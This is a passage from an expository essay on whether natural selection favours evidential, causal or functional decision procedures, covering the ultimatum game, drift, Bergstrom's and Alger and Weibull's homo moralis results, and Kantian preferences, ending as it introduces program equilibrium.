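The formula achieves this by ignoring what causes the correlation, which matters to CDT. Siblings match because they inherited the same trait, and neither one's behaviour causes the other's. In the detection model, however, being a cooperator affects whom an agent plays. A CDT agent that could choose its type before the first round would therefore choose to be a cooperator whenever cooperators made up more than 75% of the population. If it could choose again after meeting its final partner, it would defect. Correlation through detection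 can thus favour agents who commit in advance for causal reasons, so it is weaker evidence that selection favours distinctively evidential reasoning.

### Formula, behaviour and reasoning

Skyrms's work fully supports the claim that the fitness formula is evidential in form. The claim follows from the definition of an average, since a type's mean payoff depends on the partners that type actually meets. Martens's causal version doesn't contradict this claim, because the same condition for a trait to spread can often be written in more than one way.

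A stronger claim is that selection produces agents who behave as EDT agents would. This holds in Skyrms's dilemma if each type always performs one act, and the EDT agent cares only about fitness and knows nothing about its partner beyond the pairing frequencies. If the EDT agent learns that its partner has already cooperated, it will defect, because defecting then gives it a fitness of 1 instead of 0.9. An agent with an inherited habit of cooperating will still cooperate.

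The claim can also fail when agents inherit a decision procedure instead of a single act. Selection then depends on the average payoffs of procedures, while an EDT agent compares acts. In the smoking example, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, which can lead EDT agents to abstain without becoming any healthier. If the gene is equally common among CDT and EDT agents, and the pleasure of smoking adds 1 to fitness, CDT agents' average fitness is 1 higher when EDT agents abstain. Skyrms's formula, applied to procedures, therefore favours CDT.

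These results do not support the claim that selected agents reason by EDT. Paternotte notes that individuals can act as if they were maximising something without elaborate cognitive abilities. The yeast cells that clump together benefit from correlation without calculating probabilities. Among agents that can reason, cooperation between siblings could come from EDT with selfish goals, CDT with concern for relatives, a commitment made in advance or simple habit.

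## The ultimatum game in the 1990s: why selection leaves rare and hypothetical choices open

When different procedures lead to the same acts, selection does not determine which procedure agents use. It can also fail to determine the acts themselves in situations that seldom or never arise. Economists and philosophers studied this in the 1990s with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if not, neither gets anything.

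A responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. Most people don't play this way. In *"Anything Goes" in an Ultimatum Game?*, Vanderschraaf (2025) summarises experiments showing that in societies used to markets and cooperation, the typical offer is 40% to 50%, and responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time.

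A responder who turns down money to carry out a policy acts like a precommitted agent. The policy can earn the responder more money if proposers expect it, because they then make better offers and the responder never has to refuse. Skyrms's *Commitment* (2012) opens with an extreme case, the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off a devastating nuclear explosion if an enemy attacks. Carrying out the threat would be a disaster, but the country that makes it loses nothing by keeping it in place if it deters every attack.

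### A threat that costs nothing

Suppose that every proposer offers half and every responder would refuse anything less. No proposer gains by offering less, and no responder gains by becoming more accepting, since there are no low offers to accept. This is a Nash equilibrium, but traditional game theory rejects it because a responder who received a low offer would do better to accept it. The theory instead predicts the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every planned reply is the best one available, even to offers that nobody makes.

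Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, asked whether trial-and-error learning would lead there. In their simplest version, a high offer gives both players 2, and responders always accept it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if not. Let x be the share of proposers who make high offers and y the share of responders who would accept low ones. The replicator dynamics are

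dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

A high offer earns the proposer 2 and a low one earns 3y on average, where y is the share of responders who accept low offers, so high offers spread while y is below two thirds. Accepting a low offer earns a responder 1, but low offers arrive only with frequency 1 − x, where x is the share of proposers who make high offers. Selection against refusing low offers therefore disappears as those offers do. If half the proposers start with high offers and 30% of responders would accept low ones, the population ends up with only high offers, and about half the responders would still refuse a low one. If half the responders accept low offers at the start, high offers spread at first but then die out, and all responders end up accepting low offers.

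This result might depend on low offers vanishing completely, so Gale and colleagues added noise. In each population, a small fraction of agents mistake the game for another one while learning and pick a strategy at random. Noise among proposers keeps producing low offers, so refusers keep losing money, while noise among responders keeps producing new refusers. In the two-offer game, the threat of refusal can survive small amounts of noise only if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. If they are ten times as noisy, the population can settle with 47% of responders refusing low offers. A low offer then earns the proposer 3 × 0.53 = 1.59 on average, less than the 2 from a high offer.

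In the full version, proposers offer from 1 to 40 of the 40 units, and each responder has a minimum acceptable offer. All strategies start out equally common.

| Noise among responders, relative to proposers | Most common final offer |
|---|---|
| At least 10 times as much | 9 |
| The same | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth or less | 1 |

With no noise, the final offer is also 9. Gale and colleagues expect responders to be the noisier side because people take less care when less is at stake, and a responder who faces a tiny offer has almost nothing to lose. When they made noise depend on the stakes, the final offer was 9 in all sixteen settings they tried. They caution against attaching importance to the number itself, which changes with the kind of mistakes responders make.

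Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that the size of the offers comes mostly from these mistakes. A random strategy demands about half the money on average, so noise pushes demands upwards. When they let agents move only a few steps from their previous strategy, it took much more noise to produce the same offers. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the offers. But whether the upward push is an artefact depends on where mistakes come from. If confused responders fall back on habits from everyday bargaining, where splits are more even, their mistakes would be biased upwards.

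Akdeniz and van Veelen also write that without noise, nearly all starting populations end at the lowest offer. This conflicts with the noise-free result of 9 above and with Vanderschraaf's simulations of a smaller game, in which only 35% of random starting points led to the lowest offer.

### Skyrms's mixtures

*Evolution of the Social Contract* (Skyrms 2014, first published in 1996) models agents who take turns as proposer and responder. Each agent has one of eight strategies, which combine a fair or greedy offer with one of four rules for responding: accept both offers, refuse both, accept only the fair one, or accept only the greedy one. Skyrms uses simulations to explore how weakly dominated strategies survive, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

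Suppose the players divide a cake of ten slices, and the proposer offers either five slices or one. If all eight strategies start equally common, the replicator dynamics lead to a population in which everyone makes the greedy offer. About 87% would accept either offer, and the other 13% would accept one slice but refuse five. Refusing five slices is absurd, but the strategy survives because fair offers disappear before selection can eliminate it.

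A population that starts differently ends with a different mixture. Suppose 60% of agents initially make fair offers, 95% accept fair offers and 30% accept greedy ones, with the three traits distributed independently. Everyone ends up making fair offers, and about 64% would still refuse a greedy one. How agents would reply to greedy offers, which nobody makes any more, depends on the population's history.

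### Selection against drift

People often leave a tip in a restaurant they will never visit again. Gale and colleagues think such customs survive because the sums are too small and the occasions too rare for selection to remove them. A short calculation shows how rare the occasions must be for a custom to survive.

Suppose a problem arises with frequency f, and the worse answer costs a fraction d of fitness each time it does. On average, the worse answer lowers fitness by

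s = f × d,

which biologists call the selection coefficient. The replicator dynamics assume an infinitely large population, where any positive s eventually has an effect. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, point out in reviewing Skyrms's book that finite populations add drift. In a population of N agents, drift dominates once s falls below roughly 1/N.

If a problem comes up once in a million opportunities and the worse answer lowers fitness by a tenth, s is 0.000001 × 0.1, or one in ten million. The table gives a single mutant's chance of eventually taking over, relative to a mutant whose answer has no effect on fitness. It uses the standard formula for agents that each copy one parent.

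| Population size (N) | N × s | Mutant with the better answer | Mutant with the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.999 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 10 million | 1 | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| 100 million | 10 | 20 | 0.00000004 |

Among 10,000 agents, the better answer is barely more likely to take over than the worse one. Among 100 million, selection works reliably, but the better answer takes about 46 million generations to grow from 1% of the population to half.

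Copying errors can overwhelm selection this weak at any population size. If one agent in 100,000 per generation picks an answer at random, the worse answer stays at nearly 50%, because errors introduce it about as often as they remove it. Noise among responders has the same effect in Gale and colleagues' model, where s is the share of low offers multiplied by the 1 unit lost by refusing.

### Rare, unmet and impossible problems

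A larger population or more time can help selection act on choices in a rare problem. If the problem has never arisen, like transparent boxes in a population that has met only opaque ones, s is exactly zero, and neither population size nor time makes any difference. Once the problem appears, the choices left by drift begin to affect fitness.

An agent's payoff can depend on how it would answer a request it will never face. In counterfactual mugging, a philosophical puzzle that Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, she asks for nothing and gives the agent 10,000 dollars if she predicts that it would have paid on tails.

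An agent whose coin lands tails can only lose by paying, so CDT and EDT agents refuse, while FDT agents and agents that committed in advance pay. Selection can still favour paying, because it depends on each policy's average result across heads and tails. If each agent has its own coin and dollars count as fitness, half the payers gain $10,000 and half lose $100, so payers gain $4,950 on average and refusers gain nothing.

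This works only if the predictor really plays both branches of the gamble. If a single toss decides for the whole population and lands tails, all payers lose 100 and nobody collects a prize. The same happens if she always asks for money and merely claims that the coin could have landed heads. If a shared toss recurs every generation, payers can outgrow refusers over time, as long as a run of tails does not wipe them out first. With a baseline fitness of 1,000, one tails and one heads multiply the ratio of payers to refusers by 0.9 × 11 = 9.9.

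Agents other than predictors can also act on hypothetical answers. In the model in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000), proposers may learn what a responder has accepted before. Suppose a proposer dividing ten slices knows the responder's minimum with probability p and offers exactly that, and otherwise offers one slice. A responder who accepts anything always gets one slice, while one who insists on five gets 5p slices on average and so does better when p is above 20%. Here f has to include how often others act on an answer, as well as how often the agent has to give it.

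Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that the laboratory results require some benefit of this kind. If refusals were only mistakes that selection had not yet removed, higher minimum demands should always be rarer than lower ones, but experiments do not find that pattern. Reputation can also favor accepting poor offers. Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, suggests that a weak animal might do best this way, because stronger animals would then choose it as a partner more often.

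### Indirect invasion

How agents would respond to offers that nobody currently makes can determine which strategies can invade later. In the population described above, everyone offers five slices and 64% would refuse an offer of one. The other 36% would accept, and while nobody makes greedy offers they earn as much as the refusers, so their share drifts. A greedy proposer keeps nine slices if the responder accepts, compared with five for a fair proposer. Greedy proposers can therefore invade once more than five ninths of the population, or about 56%, would accept one slice.

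Drift alone can take the population there. Because drift leaves a type's share unchanged on average, the chance that accepters reach 56% before they disappear is 36/56, or about 64%. Theorists call this process indirect invasion. A neutral mutant spreads by chance, which allows a third type to invade that could not have done so before. Danielson's conditional cooperators and some programs that read each other's source code are vulnerable to the same process.

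In the ultimatum game, drift doesn't readily lead a population back from greedy offers to fair ones. Once every offer is greedy, a responder who refuses one slice loses that slice in every game, so such responders cannot spread by drift. Agents who would refuse five slices can spread, because nobody offers five, but they only make fair offers less profitable. Gale and colleagues likewise expect random shocks to bring the population to the subgame-perfect equilibrium in what they call the "ultralong run", though they think this would take too long to matter in experiments.

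Neutral drift can also be harmless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strategies A and B earn 1 against every opponent, while C and D earn one half. The shares of A and B drift indefinitely, but C and D cannot invade any mixture of them. Theorists call these mixtures an evolutionarily stable set. Mixtures of accepters and refusers in the bargaining game do not form such a set because the two types respond differently to greedy newcomers.

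### One procedure for many problems

Skyrms's agents can inherit any combination of replies, including accepting one slice and refusing five. Real agents rarely carry a separate answer for each possible problem. If one general procedure produces all their answers, their answers to problems they never meet cannot vary independently, because changing one would mean changing the procedure, and with it their answers to common problems.

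Vanderschraaf's simulations show how much this can matter. A proposer offers one, two, three, four or five sixths of a pie. In one version, responders can have any of the 32 possible combinations of replies to these offers. In another, each responder accepts every offer at or above a single threshold. The table gives the share of 10,000 random starting points that led to the lowest offer.

| Noise among proposers | Noise among responders | Any combination of replies | Single threshold |
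|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 67% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 72% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 100% | 41% |

Part of the difference comes from the starting points. If all 32 combinations are equally common, half the responders accept each offer, so the lowest offer is the most profitable. If all five thresholds are equally common, only a fifth of responders accept the lowest offer and three fifths accept half the pie, so proposers do best at first by offering half.

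A threshold also determines how a responder would reply to offers that nobody makes, since a responder who accepts one sixth must accept everything higher. When the reply to each offer could vary separately, populations that reached the lowest offer kept a mixture of all sixteen combinations of replies that accept it. With 1% noise on both sides, only 16% of responders would have accepted every offer.

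Generality also affects selection, because a procedure's advantage is the sum of f × d over all the problems it handles. Suppose a habit of refusing insulting offers raises fitness by 1% through everyday bargaining and lowers it by one part in ten million through anonymous, one-off games. The everyday gain is 100,000 times larger, so the habit spreads. This may be why people refuse money in laboratories. Barrett and colleagues doubt that human ancestors, who lived in small bands and had reputations to maintain, ever faced true one-off ultimatum games. Gale and colleagues similarly suggest that people bring norms from ordinary bargaining, where refusing can signal toughness or a willingness to look elsewhere. A general procedure therefore gives an answer even to a problem that never arose while it was evolving, but selection has not acted on the quality of that answer.

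Selection can also act on the rules by which agents learn to play, as in a model Binmore and Samuelson include in *Muddling Through*. A learning rule that does well across many games may survive even if it does poorly in a few.

The reply from generality is incomplete, however, because many general procedures give the same responses in all the common cases. Vanderschraaf also tested responders who accept any offer within a range and refuse those that are too low or too high. A range is nearly as simple as a threshold, and in most of the simulations it led to similar offers. The two rules can give the same response to every offer that proposers actually make but different responses to very generous ones. People also differ in how they respond to very generous offers, and in some small-scale societies responders tend to refuse offers of more than half.

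Decision procedures can overlap in the same way. EDT and FDT each give an answer in every decision problem, and in Newcomb's problem their answers differ only when the boxes are transparent. Selection on the opaque version can therefore leave open which of the two procedures a population has. This matters for language models too, because training on a few problems can generalize to others in more than one way.

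Selection could still favour one procedure over another if they differ in how much computation they need. If needing more computation lowers one procedure's fitness by one part in 100,000, that disadvantage is a hundred times larger than the selection coefficient of one in ten million calculated above. Selection would then favour the procedure that needs less computation, even if that procedure were EDT and transparent boxes were about to appear.

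## Preference evolution from 1995: when Kantian-style reasoning is stable

An agent with preferences can use one general procedure for many problems, working out in each game which act best satisfies those preferences. Since the 1990s, economists have studied which preferences would spread if reproduction depended on payoffs, regardless of what the agents wanted. One answer resembles Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Under some conditions, agents that partly follow such a rule can resist rivals that behave differently.

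### Siblings who half follow Kant

*On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings* (Bergstrom 1993, final version 1995) begins with a species that reproduces asexually. Two sisters inherit the same strategy from their mother, so they are perfectly correlated in Skyrms's sense. Selection favours the strategy x with the highest π(x, x), where π(x, y) is again the payoff of x against y. Sisters therefore behave as if each were certain that the other would copy her.

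With two parents, a rare mutant almost always has one normal parent, so its sibling shares the mutation half the time. If the mutant plays x while everyone else plays y, its average payoff is

½π(x, x) + ½π(x, y).

The population can resist such mutants only if no x makes this larger than π(y, y). Each sibling therefore behaves as if they expected the other to imitate them with probability one half. Bergstrom calls this a semi-Kantian rule.

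This rule can differ from Hamilton's advice to value a sibling's fitness half as much as one's own. Suppose two siblings earn 3 each if they hunt a stag together. Hunting hares earns 1 whatever the other does, and hunting a stag alone earns 0. If everyone hunts hares, a sibling following Hamilton's advice values hares at 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 and the stag at 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, so it keeps hunting hares. A semi-Kantian sibling values the stag at ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 and hares at 1, so it switches. Selection favors the switch, because mutant stag hunters earn 1.5 on average while hare hunters earn 1. The two rules always lead to the same choice when costs and benefits add, as Hamilton assumed.

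The semi-Kantian rule assumes that a single copy of the mutant gene changes behaviour. A recessive gene has no effect unless an individual inherits two copies, and Bergstrom shows that the relevant average is then π(x, x)/5 + 3π(x, y)/5 + π(y, x)/5. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for mutual defection, 1 for cheating and 0 for being cheated, defectors among cooperating siblings have a semi-Kantian average of 0.55. This is less than the 0.6 that cooperators earn, so a dominant gene for defection dies out, but a recessive gene for defection spreads because its average is 0.62.

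### The index of assortativity

*The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom 2001, published 2003) extended the analysis beyond siblings. Its index of assortativity, σ, is the chance that an individual of a given type meets that type, minus the chance that an individual of the other type does, when mutants are very rare. Residents then hardly ever meet a mutant, so σ is in effect the chance that a mutant meets another mutant. It is zero under random pairing and one half for siblings, like Hamilton's relatedness. Skyrms, whose formula for correlated pairing has the same structure, recommended the paper as a fuller development of his own view.

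In Skyrms's dilemma, the payoffs are 0.9 for mutual cooperation, 0.6 for mutual defection, 1 for cheating and 0 for being cheated. If σ stays constant as the population changes, two short calculations explain the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3.

- A rare defector among cooperators earns 0.6σ + 1 × (1 − σ) = 1 − 0.4σ. This is less than the cooperators' 0.9 if σ is above 1/4, so cooperation then resists invasion.
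- A rare cooperator among defectors earns 0.9σ + 0 × (1 − σ) = 0.9σ. This is more than the defectors' 0.6 if σ is above 2/3, so cooperation then invades.

Siblings fall between the two thresholds, so in this game kinship can protect cooperation but cannot get it started.

*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) gives a hypothetical example of assortativity without kinship, in which business students form partnerships after graduating. Suppose a class has 100 students, a teacher changes the ethics of 40 of them, and half of all partnerships are between classmates. The probability that a student with the new ethics has a partner who shares them is then ½ × 39/99, or about 0.2, even though nobody can see anyone else's ethics. This would be slightly too low to protect cooperation in Skyrms's dilemma.

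### Visible and hidden preferences

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. Agents act on their preferences, their actions determine their payoffs, and their payoffs determine which preferences spread. An agent that cares about something other than its own payoff can sometimes earn more than one that cares only about its payoff.

In one well-known case, managers care about sales as well as profits. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their combined output. If both maximise profit, each produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one manager likes sales enough to act as if each unit earned 3 more than it does.

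The sales lover's preference raises its profit only if the rival can see it and cuts output in response. When the rival can see it, the rival expects high output and reduces its own. The sales lover then produces 6 units and earns 18, while the profit-maximising rival produces 3 and earns 9. If the rival cannot see the preference, and nearly all managers maximise profit, the rival keeps producing 4. The sales lover then produces 5.5 and earns 13.75, less than the usual 16.

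Sales lovers whose preferences are visible would take over from profit maximisers, since they earn 10 even against each other, while a profit maximiser earns only 9 against them. They might not last, however. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that only efficient outcomes can survive when preferences are fully visible (recounted in Wang and Wu, 2026, *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*). In an inefficient population, mutants that recognise each other can spread as Robson's handshakers do.

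Ok and Vega-Redondo showed in 2001 that payoff maximisers win when preferences are hidden and pairing is random, and Dekel and colleagues confirmed it. Conditional cooperators do badly in this setting because they can't tell whom to cooperate with. Under random pairing, rare mutants are also no more likely than anyone else to meet a mutant, so they can't make up for what they lose to the residents.

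### The homo moralis theorem

Alger and Weibull keep preferences hidden but allow any degree of assortativity. They consider agents that maximise

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where x is the agent's own strategy and y is its partner's. The first term is the agent's actual payoff, and the second is what it would earn if its partner acted as it does. They call such an agent homo moralis, and κ is its degree of morality. At κ = 0, it simply maximises its payoff. At κ = 1, it does whatever would be best if both players did it, regardless of what its partner actually does.

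Their theorem assumes that payoffs change continuously with the players' strategies. Agents know how common each type is and how likely they are to meet it, though not which type they have met. They play an equilibrium, in which each type's strategy is a best response given this information. The theorem has two parts:

- Homo moralis with κ = σ is evolutionarily stable against all types that behave differently from it as rare mutants. This requires that it have only one best reply to each strategy it could settle on among its own kind.
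- A type that settles on a single strategy is unstable if homo moralis with κ = σ would not settle on that strategy. This requires that, for every possible strategy, some mutant type always prefers it.

The first part holds because residents already do what would be best for a rare mutant. A mutant meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise. If mutants play x and residents play y, a mutant's average payoff is (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x), which is what a resident with κ = σ maximises. In equilibrium, y is the best choice of x, so a mutant can at most equal the residents' payoff, and only by playing y.

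For example, suppose two partners contribute to a shared project. A contribution of x costs the contributor x²/2 and gives each partner x, so π(x, y) = x + y − x²/2. A payoff maximiser contributes 1, and homo moralis contributes 1 + κ. If σ and κ are both one half, residents contribute 1.5 and earn 1.875.

| Rare mutant's contribution | Payoff against a resident | Payoff against another mutant | Average payoff |
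|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 2.5 | 0.875 | 1.875 | 1.375 |

Less generous mutants can do well against residents but do badly against each other. More generous mutants do badly against residents but well against each other, unless they contribute so much that they would do better together by contributing less.

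Homo moralis sometimes behaves just like a payoff maximiser. In Skyrms's dilemma, both defect if κ is below 1/4, so selection cannot separate them. Alger and Weibull also analyse a dilemma with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for cheating and 2 for being cheated. Homo moralis again defects below 1/4 and cooperates above 2/3. In between, it cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is two thirds when κ is one half. It mixes in this game because a cheat and a victim together earn 9, while a cooperating pair and a defecting pair earn an average of 8 per pair.

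The theory can also explain giving without assuming a taste for fairness. Suppose chance gives one player 100 and the other 20, the richer one can share, and fitness rises with the logarithm of wealth. Homo moralis gives 40 if κ is 1, 20 if κ is one half, and nothing if κ is 0.2 or less. Either player could have been the lucky one, so a rule of giving insures those who follow it against bad luck.

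The stable degree of morality, κ, depends on how agents meet, so the same person could be highly moral at home and nearly selfish in a market. If people can recognise each other's group, and a new moral outlook arises in just one group, Alger and Weibull predict some morality within groups and none between them. Paying people to do the right thing would change their behaviour by changing their payoffs, but selection would not change κ unless the pattern of meetings changed.

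### The same sum as an evidential calculation

Suppose an EDT agent cares only about its own payoff and believes that its partner will copy its act with probability σ and otherwise play y. Its expected payoff from x is

σπ(x, x) + (1 − σ)π(x, y).

This is the utility of homo moralis with κ = σ, so in the contribution game with σ = 1/2, the EDT agent contributes 1.5, as homo moralis does.

A CDT agent can do the same without believing that anyone will copy it. This is the more natural reading of the model, because homo moralis takes its partner's strategy as given when it chooses its best reply. It contributes more because it values acting as it would want both partners to act. The difference is in its goals, as it was for the CDT agent that valued its sibling's fitness at half its own.

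Alger and Weibull also show that the same strategies are stable when agents inherit them directly, without any reasoning. Bergstrom had already pointed out that in an unchanging environment, we cannot tell inherited preferences from hard-wired acts. If the environment changes, agents with preferences can adapt their acts to it, so selection may favour them over hard-wired agents.

Another difficulty for the evidential reading is that σ describes mutants. In a population where everyone contributes 1.5, a resident who contributes 1 by accident still meets a partner who contributes 1.5. The act is evidence about the partner only if it comes from an inherited difference that the partner might share. An EDT agent could not learn σ by watching such a population, because nobody in it behaves differently. The agent would have to infer σ from something else, such as knowledge of who is related to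 whom.

The two kinds of reasoning can lead to different behaviour when an agent has more information. As in Skyrms's dilemma, an EDT agent stops cooperating once it knows what its partner has done, so it contributes only 1. Homo moralis still contributes 1.5 if it applies the same κ. An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart by giving them an unfamiliar problem, but not by observing the choices that selection originally favoured.

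### Moralists against altruists

An altruist who gives its partner's payoff a weight of α maximises π(x, y) + απ(y, x). Alger and Weibull use an example suggested by Ariel Rubinstein to stress how much this can differ from morality. Two players earn nothing if they choose the same act. If they choose differently, the one who plays A earns 2 and the one who plays B earns 1. In a country where everyone plays A, a perfectly moral visitor (κ = 1) chooses each act half the time, because that would be best if both players did it. An altruist and a payoff maximiser would both play B, so the locals do better with a selfish visitor than with a perfectly moral one.

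In many games, however, altruists and Kantians behave alike. *Ethics, Evolution, and Games among neighbors* (Bergstrom, 2009) compares full altruists with full Kantians in games where payoffs vary smoothly. When both players make the same choice, the two types judge a small change from it to be equally good or bad. They can still disagree about larger changes, or about whether that choice is a maximum or a minimum. In the contribution game, altruists with α at one half also contribute 1.5.

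Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, asked whether homo moralis or regular altruists win when the two behave differently, and also found a counterexample to the theorem. In a game where one partner's effort partly replaces the other's, homo moralis with κ = σ = ½ chooses an effort of 1.5 and earns 3.75. A mutant that picks 1.45 or 1.55 at random earns 3.75124 and can invade. The theorem still holds if one excludes mutants with preferences of this unusual shape, and Akdeniz and colleagues call the failure relatively minor.

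A more serious problem is the definition of stability, which counts a type as stable if it earns more than rare mutants in every equilibrium. This condition is automatically true if no equilibrium exists. Alger and Weibull had acknowledged this case in a footnote, but Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, call it a loophole because the type counts as stable without any comparison of payoffs. They are right that a type has not been shown to resist mutants if the model leaves its behaviour undefined.

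The 2020 paper gives a simple game where this happens. Each player's benefit depends only on the larger of the two efforts, so a player who exerts effort x against effort y gets π(x, y) = 4 × max(x, y) − x². With σ at one half, homo moralis has no single effort level that is a best reply to itself. Letting agents randomise is the obvious fix, but there are two ways to apply the Kantian test to an agent that randomises.

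Homo moralis can judge each possible effort by asking what would happen if the partner made exactly the same effort. It then spreads its effort evenly between 1 and 2 and earns about 4.33. A mutant that chooses between 0.5 and 2.5 at random earns 4.75 and invades. Altruists with α at one half spread their effort between 0 and 3 and earn 5 among themselves. They do better because less effort is wasted when one partner works hard and the other rests, while this version of homo moralis considers only cases where both work equally hard. In a related family of games, Akdeniz and colleagues find that altruist mutants earn more than homo moralis whenever the two behave differently.

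The other way is to ask what would happen if the partner used the same random rule but drew from it independently. No mutant can earn more than this version of homo moralis in an equilibrium where mutants are vanishingly rare. But Akdeniz and colleagues prove that altruists with α = σ can also settle on any behaviour this homo moralis settles on, so most of the contrast between the two disappears. They get the same two results if partners coordinate on different roles instead of randomising.

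Altruists can also settle on behaviour that homo moralis would abandon. Suppose two partners earn 1 each if both play A, c each if both play B, and nothing otherwise, where c is more than 1. Altruists can get stuck playing A, because switching alone helps nobody. Mutants who play B meet each other with probability σ and earn σc on average, so they invade if σ is above 1/c. Bergstrom's siblings who escape from hunting hares are a similar case. Homo moralis is therefore better at escaping bad conventions, although altruists do equally well once everyone plays B.

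Alger and Weibull's 2016 extension of their 2013 homo moralis theorem to larger groups claimed that certain other types are unstable, but the proof assumed that equilibria existed when the stated conditions did not guarantee it. Their 2023 correction proves instability under a stronger condition that guarantees that equilibria exist, and also extends the 2013 theorem. The correction fixes the claim about which types are unstable, but it doesn't show that morality outcompetes altruism.

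### Choosing partners

Homo moralis cannot choose its partner, so the theorem doesn't cover the search for good partners or the mimics who might exploit that search. Bergstrom's 2001 paper already considered players who select partners using partly informative cues. Wang and Wu go further and let two agents leave their partners for each other whenever both would prefer the new match and can agree on how to play.

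When agents can see each other's types, neither pure selfishness nor pure concern for total payoff is safe. Suppose a dilemma pays 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector. Two selfish agents both defect and earn 2 each. An agent that cares only about the pair's total will cooperate with a defector, because their combined payoff of 11 is the highest available. The cooperator earns 1 and the defector earns 10, and neither wants to change its action.

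Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preferences that do better, which they call "morally constrained selfish" and "parochial efficient". Morally constrained selfish agents insist on the highest total and then want as much of it as they can get. In this dilemma, one stuck in the victim's role would leave and find another of its kind, and the two could toss a coin for the roles and average 5.5 each. Parochial efficient agents also want the highest total, but get satisfaction only from partners of their own type.

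Only the parochial agents keep their advantage when types are hidden. A morally constrained agent that proposes a new partnership risks attracting a cheat, so it may stay in a bad match. A parochial agent gets nothing from partners of other types, so this risk doesn't deter it. In every stable outcome, agents pair with others who carry the same public label, and any group that may contain parochial agents plays efficiently. The parochial agents then earn at least as much on average as any competitor.

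This resembles a green beard, except that the agents sort themselves by choosing partners instead of by a mark that reveals their type. The result depends on their being able to find and change partners freely. In Frank's model, by contrast, searching lowered cooperators' payoffs, and they could die out when they were rare. In a related result from 2017, Jonathan Newton let assortativity itself evolve and found that Kantian preferences can prevail when their bearers also favour meeting their own kind.

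### Free riders and the reference point

Kantian agents can also protect themselves from free riders by changing what they imagine everyone doing. The economist John Roemer proposed a rule that differs from homo moralis. His Kantian agent settles on a contribution only if it would not gain from everyone multiplying their contributions by any common factor. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, show that this agent's vulnerability to free riders depends on the point from which contributions are measured.

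The contribution game illustrates their result. Two Kantians can each contribute 2 and earn 2, while two payoff maximisers each contribute 1 and earn 1.5. When a Kantian meets a payoff maximiser, the outcome depends on whether the Kantian imagines scaling whole contributions or only the part above the selfish level of 1.

| What the Kantian imagines scaling | Kantian's contribution | Kantian's payoff | Payoff maximiser's payoff |
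|---|---|---|---|
| Whole contributions | 1.62 | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| Only the part above 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first case, the Kantian imagines that giving more would make its partner do the same. In the second, the partner contributes nothing above the selfish level, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so the Kantian has no reason to give extra. With random pairing, the first kind of Kantian dies out. The second kind earns as much as payoff maximisers when it meets them and more when it meets its own kind, so it can spread from small numbers and resist invasion.

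Sloev and Lianos assume that types are visible and that two Kantians settle on the efficient contribution of 2, although contributing 1 each would also pass the test. If they settled on 1, the payoff advantage would disappear. Because types are assumed to be visible, the new starting point doesn't stop mimics. A payoff maximiser that passed for a Kantian would contribute 1 while its partner contributed 2, and would earn 2.5.

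### Evidence from people

Friedel Bolle and Peter Ockenfels tested moral motives in a prisoner's dilemma experiment in 1990. Personal moral standards, which differed from subject to subject, explained their results better than altruism did. Alger and Weibull propose a more direct test of homo moralis, in which subjects would play with random partners, learn how the group as a whole had behaved, and then play again. Researchers could estimate a separate κ for each person and compare the model's fit with that of altruism or fairness models.

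People in experiments often explain their choices by saying they wanted to do the right thing. That fits homo moralis, but it is weak evidence for a particular utility function, because an altruist or someone following a habit could say the same.

Akdeniz and colleagues also compare humans with other species and find mixed support for the idea that morality comes from assortative matching with hidden preferences. Humans recognise kin relatively well, and culture gives them extra ways to meet people like themselves. However, human populations are not unusually assortative genetically, and people behave morally towards strangers whose relatedness to them is zero. Humans are also better than other animals at inferring what others want, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation that requires hidden preferences.

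## Programs that read each other's source code

Computer programs that read each other's source code before acting can cooperate with some types of partner and defect against others. Homo moralis cannot do this because it cannot see its partner's preferences. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses its player's move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

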